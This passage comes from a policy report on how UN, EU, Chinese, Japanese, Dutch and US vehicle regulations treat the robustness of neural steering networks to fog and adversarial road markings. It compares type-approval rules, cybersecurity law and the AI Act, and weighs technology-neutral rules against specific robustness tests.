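Regulation No. 185 doesn't cover the many end-to-end systems sold as driver assistance. UN Regulation No. 171, in countries that apply it, covers systems that continuously steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible, and the rules are meant to be technologically neutral.

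The regulation combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents with track and road tests, and it requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. If the driver looks away, the car must give a warning within five seconds. In five seconds at 108 km/h, the constant steering error of 0.075° from the earlier example would move the car 4.9 m sideways if neither the network nor the driver corrected it. An attentive driver would probably stop the drift early, but the monitoring can't guarantee that the driver is watching the road when it starts.

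An older regulation, UN Regulation No. 157, is more specific. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane but can ask the driver to take over. The car must not cross a lane marking, and the regulation includes a lane-keeping test of at least five minutes. The car must also have a strategy, such as slowing down or handing control back, for conditions that shorten its sensors' range. This requirement is closer to a rule about fog, although the manufacturer designs the strategy.

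China takes part in the UN's work and also writes its own mandatory standards. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft standard for driver assistance that would set compulsory requirements from 2027 for systems that keep to one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route. For automated driving, China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the national regulation would build on the global draft with "additional and more detailed provisions". Those provisions could include robustness tests, but she didn't specify what they would cover.

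### Does cybersecurity law reach a printed patch?

UN Regulation No. 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system. To get a vehicle type approved, it then has to assess the risks to that vehicle, take measures against them and test that the measures work. It also has to watch for attacks after the sale and report to the authority at least once a year. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the consolidated text, with changes up to January 2025.

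An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. The table compares them with the attacks described in earlier sections.

| Attack | Breaches a computer? | Closest threat in the annex | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering camera images from inside the car | Yes | False or manipulated messages on the car's network | Yes |
| Sound or radio waves aimed at the camera | No | Interference with sensors | Probably |
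| Poster, sticker or dirty-road patch | No | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Unclear |

The annex's example of sensor manipulation is using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor, so an attack can count without any hacking. But the annex treats this as physical manipulation of the vehicle, and a poster never touches the car. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A camera that photographs a poster correctly is working normally, and the error is in the network's response.

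A manufacturer would still be unwise to ignore printed patches, because the regulation requires it to consider any relevant risk, including those not on the list. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* records a later change, in force since January 2024, that improved the explanations and examples of spoofing (passing off false data as real). An authority could reasonably treat a false lane line as spoofing, or as a hazard that belongs in the safety case under Regulation No. 185.

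Even if Regulation No. 155 covers patches, it only requires the manufacturer to manage the risk and sets no limit on how far a patch may move the steering. The manufacturer could argue that the attack is unlikely, that a map would reveal the false line, or, for an assistance system, that the driver would intervene.

### European rules for small fleets and car parks

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to its recitals, performance requirements and tests aren't enough for such complex systems, so the manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime.

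The regulation gives an indicative figure for overall safety of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, though a manufacturer can justify another measure. A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a fatality to show this with 95% confidence from driving alone. The special scheme for these vehicles lets it register only 1,500 of each type a year, and a fleet of that size driving day and night would need about 2.3 years. The figure therefore works as a target for the safety case, but an assessor can't use it to determine how a steering network behaves in rare weather.

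The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting the limit of 1,500, starting with cars that park themselves. Its parking rules are unusually concrete. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid all collisions with people or objects that cross its path. One test places an object in eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and checks that the car stops.

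The manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that its system can detect, and that becomes the test object. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can ask for extra scenarios within the operational design domain. One authority could therefore add a test for glare at a garage exit, while another might not, or might accept a weaker result.

### How the AI Act applies to cars

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal language on manipulated input. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors and to changes in their environment. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against "adversarial examples", inputs designed to make a model fail. A steering network is a safety component of a car, so one might expect these requirements to apply to it.

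However, Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's vehicle approval laws, from most of the Act. For cars, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it adopts new rules on AI safety components under the vehicle approval laws.

A carmaker therefore can't fail type approval for breaching Article 15 directly. The article's requirements must first be brought into vehicle law, and the Commission has some freedom in how to do this, because it must take them into account but need not copy them. It could add them to Regulation 2022/1426, among other places, since it adopts such rules under one of the laws that the AI Act amended. The parking amendment of March 2026 was an early opportunity, but its recitals don't mention the AI Act, which would not generally apply for another five months.

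Article 15 would require an appropriate level of robustness, but it specifies no tolerance or set of perturbations, so someone would still have to decide what is appropriate for a car travelling at 108 km/h in fog.

### The UN's draft document on AI

The World Forum created a working group on artificial intelligence in 2025, after a proposal by the UK and Germany. The group's draft of May 2026 covers end-to-end driving systems as well as separate perception, planning and control. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the risks the draft identifies. The most relevant to steering networks are lack of robustness, operating data that differs from the training data, insufficient test coverage and limited detection of failures.

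The list is good, and each item on it has appeared in the experiments described earlier. But the draft is a reference document that gives example practices for managing each risk and leaves any binding rule to later work. When the World Forum set up the group, the EU's representative insisted that the group's results should not prejudge whether countries need to write requirements. The April version, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), notes that current regulations may need evaluating for the testing and updating of AI.

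The group has since received another year to finish. At its July meeting, it discussed weaknesses in the draft's structure and the need to separate the main ideas from implementation details. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the group aims to produce a formal document in June 2027, about five months after Regulation No. 185 enters into force.

### Japan, the Netherlands and the United States

Japan submitted a proposal on end-to-end systems for the October 2026 meeting of the UN group on automated driving. Japan sees benefits, including more flexible responses to traffic and less need for expensive detailed maps, but it is concerned that outsiders can't see how the model reaches a decision, that behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. It suggests identifying the main issues, discussing whether end-to-end systems need their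 own requirements, and then amending the rules if they do.

Robustness to altered images is closely related to the concerns in the published summary, though it isn't one of them. If a car leaves its lane, investigators could rerun the network on the recorded images, with and without the fog or the suspicious mark. This is one of the few ways to look for a cause when a network outputs only a steering command. It works only if the car recorded the images and the manufacturer kept the exact weights the car was using.

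The Dutch proposal, presented to the AI working group later in October, would regulate AI through the manufacturer's organisation. An "AI management system" would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring on the road, alongside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need AI tests for specific products or a new approval for each model update.

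Approving the process would suit companies that retrain their networks often, and an audit can find problems that a test drive can't, such as a training set with hardly any fog. But a well-organised company can still produce a network that steers badly in fog, and retraining can change a network considerably. An authority could approve the process and still require a short set of tests after each update.

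NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter. The fifteen proposed chapters include ones on the safety case, the system's capabilities, and testing with advanced methods. Any of these could cover robustness, but none of the fifteen titles mentions artificial intelligence or cybersecurity.

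### Technology-neutral rules or specific robustness tests

Technology-neutral rules regulate what the vehicle does and leave the method to the manufacturer. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomes this approach and expects it to prevent fragmented rules. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also favors performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

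The history of steering networks supports regulating how the whole car behaves rather than what the network outputs. A rule written for PilotNet in 2016 might have limited changes in the steering command, but most newer systems output a path instead. A limit on the network alone could also penalise a car whose radar, map or safety layer corrects the network's error before it changes where the car goes, which is what affects people outside it.

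Published tests can also become less useful when developers train for them. A manufacturer could pass a fixed list of image tests and learn little about how its network performs in other conditions. Similarly, Shen and colleagues' network was trained on corrupted images but still did badly in heavy fog.

The main argument for specific tests is that, under a safety case, the manufacturer proposes the conditions, the threshold and the method, and knows far more about the network than the assessor does. A common test would let authorities compare two cars in the same fog and give a cautious assessor a firm reason to refuse approval. It would also stop manufacturers from using mutual recognition to seek approval from the most lenient authority. A UN workshop to promote uniform application first met on 15 October 2026, but it can only recommend changes.

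Specific tests provide little statistical evidence on their own. Suppose a car completes a five-minute lane-keeping test in fog without leaving its lane. If departures happen at random, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one departure every 100 seconds. The safety case would still be necessary, because a short test can reject a bad network but can't show that a network is good.

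An approval test can be specific without favouring one technology. For example, a test could require a car to stay within its lane at a measured visibility of 50 m, whether it uses a steering network, a modular system or radar. The organisers could vary the road and the weather so that developers can't train for one version of the test. By contrast, a requirement to prove a bound on a neural network's output assumes a particular technology.

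The UN group that will amend Regulation No. 185 must keep its proposals performance-based and technology-neutral, and it decides by consensus. Under that mandate, it could propose a fog test on the vehicle but probably not a compulsory proof about the network. The group's final deadline for draft amendments is January 2029. Regulation No. 185 took a year to go from GRVA's approval to its expected entry into force, so if the group takes until its deadline, a new test would take effect in about January 2030.
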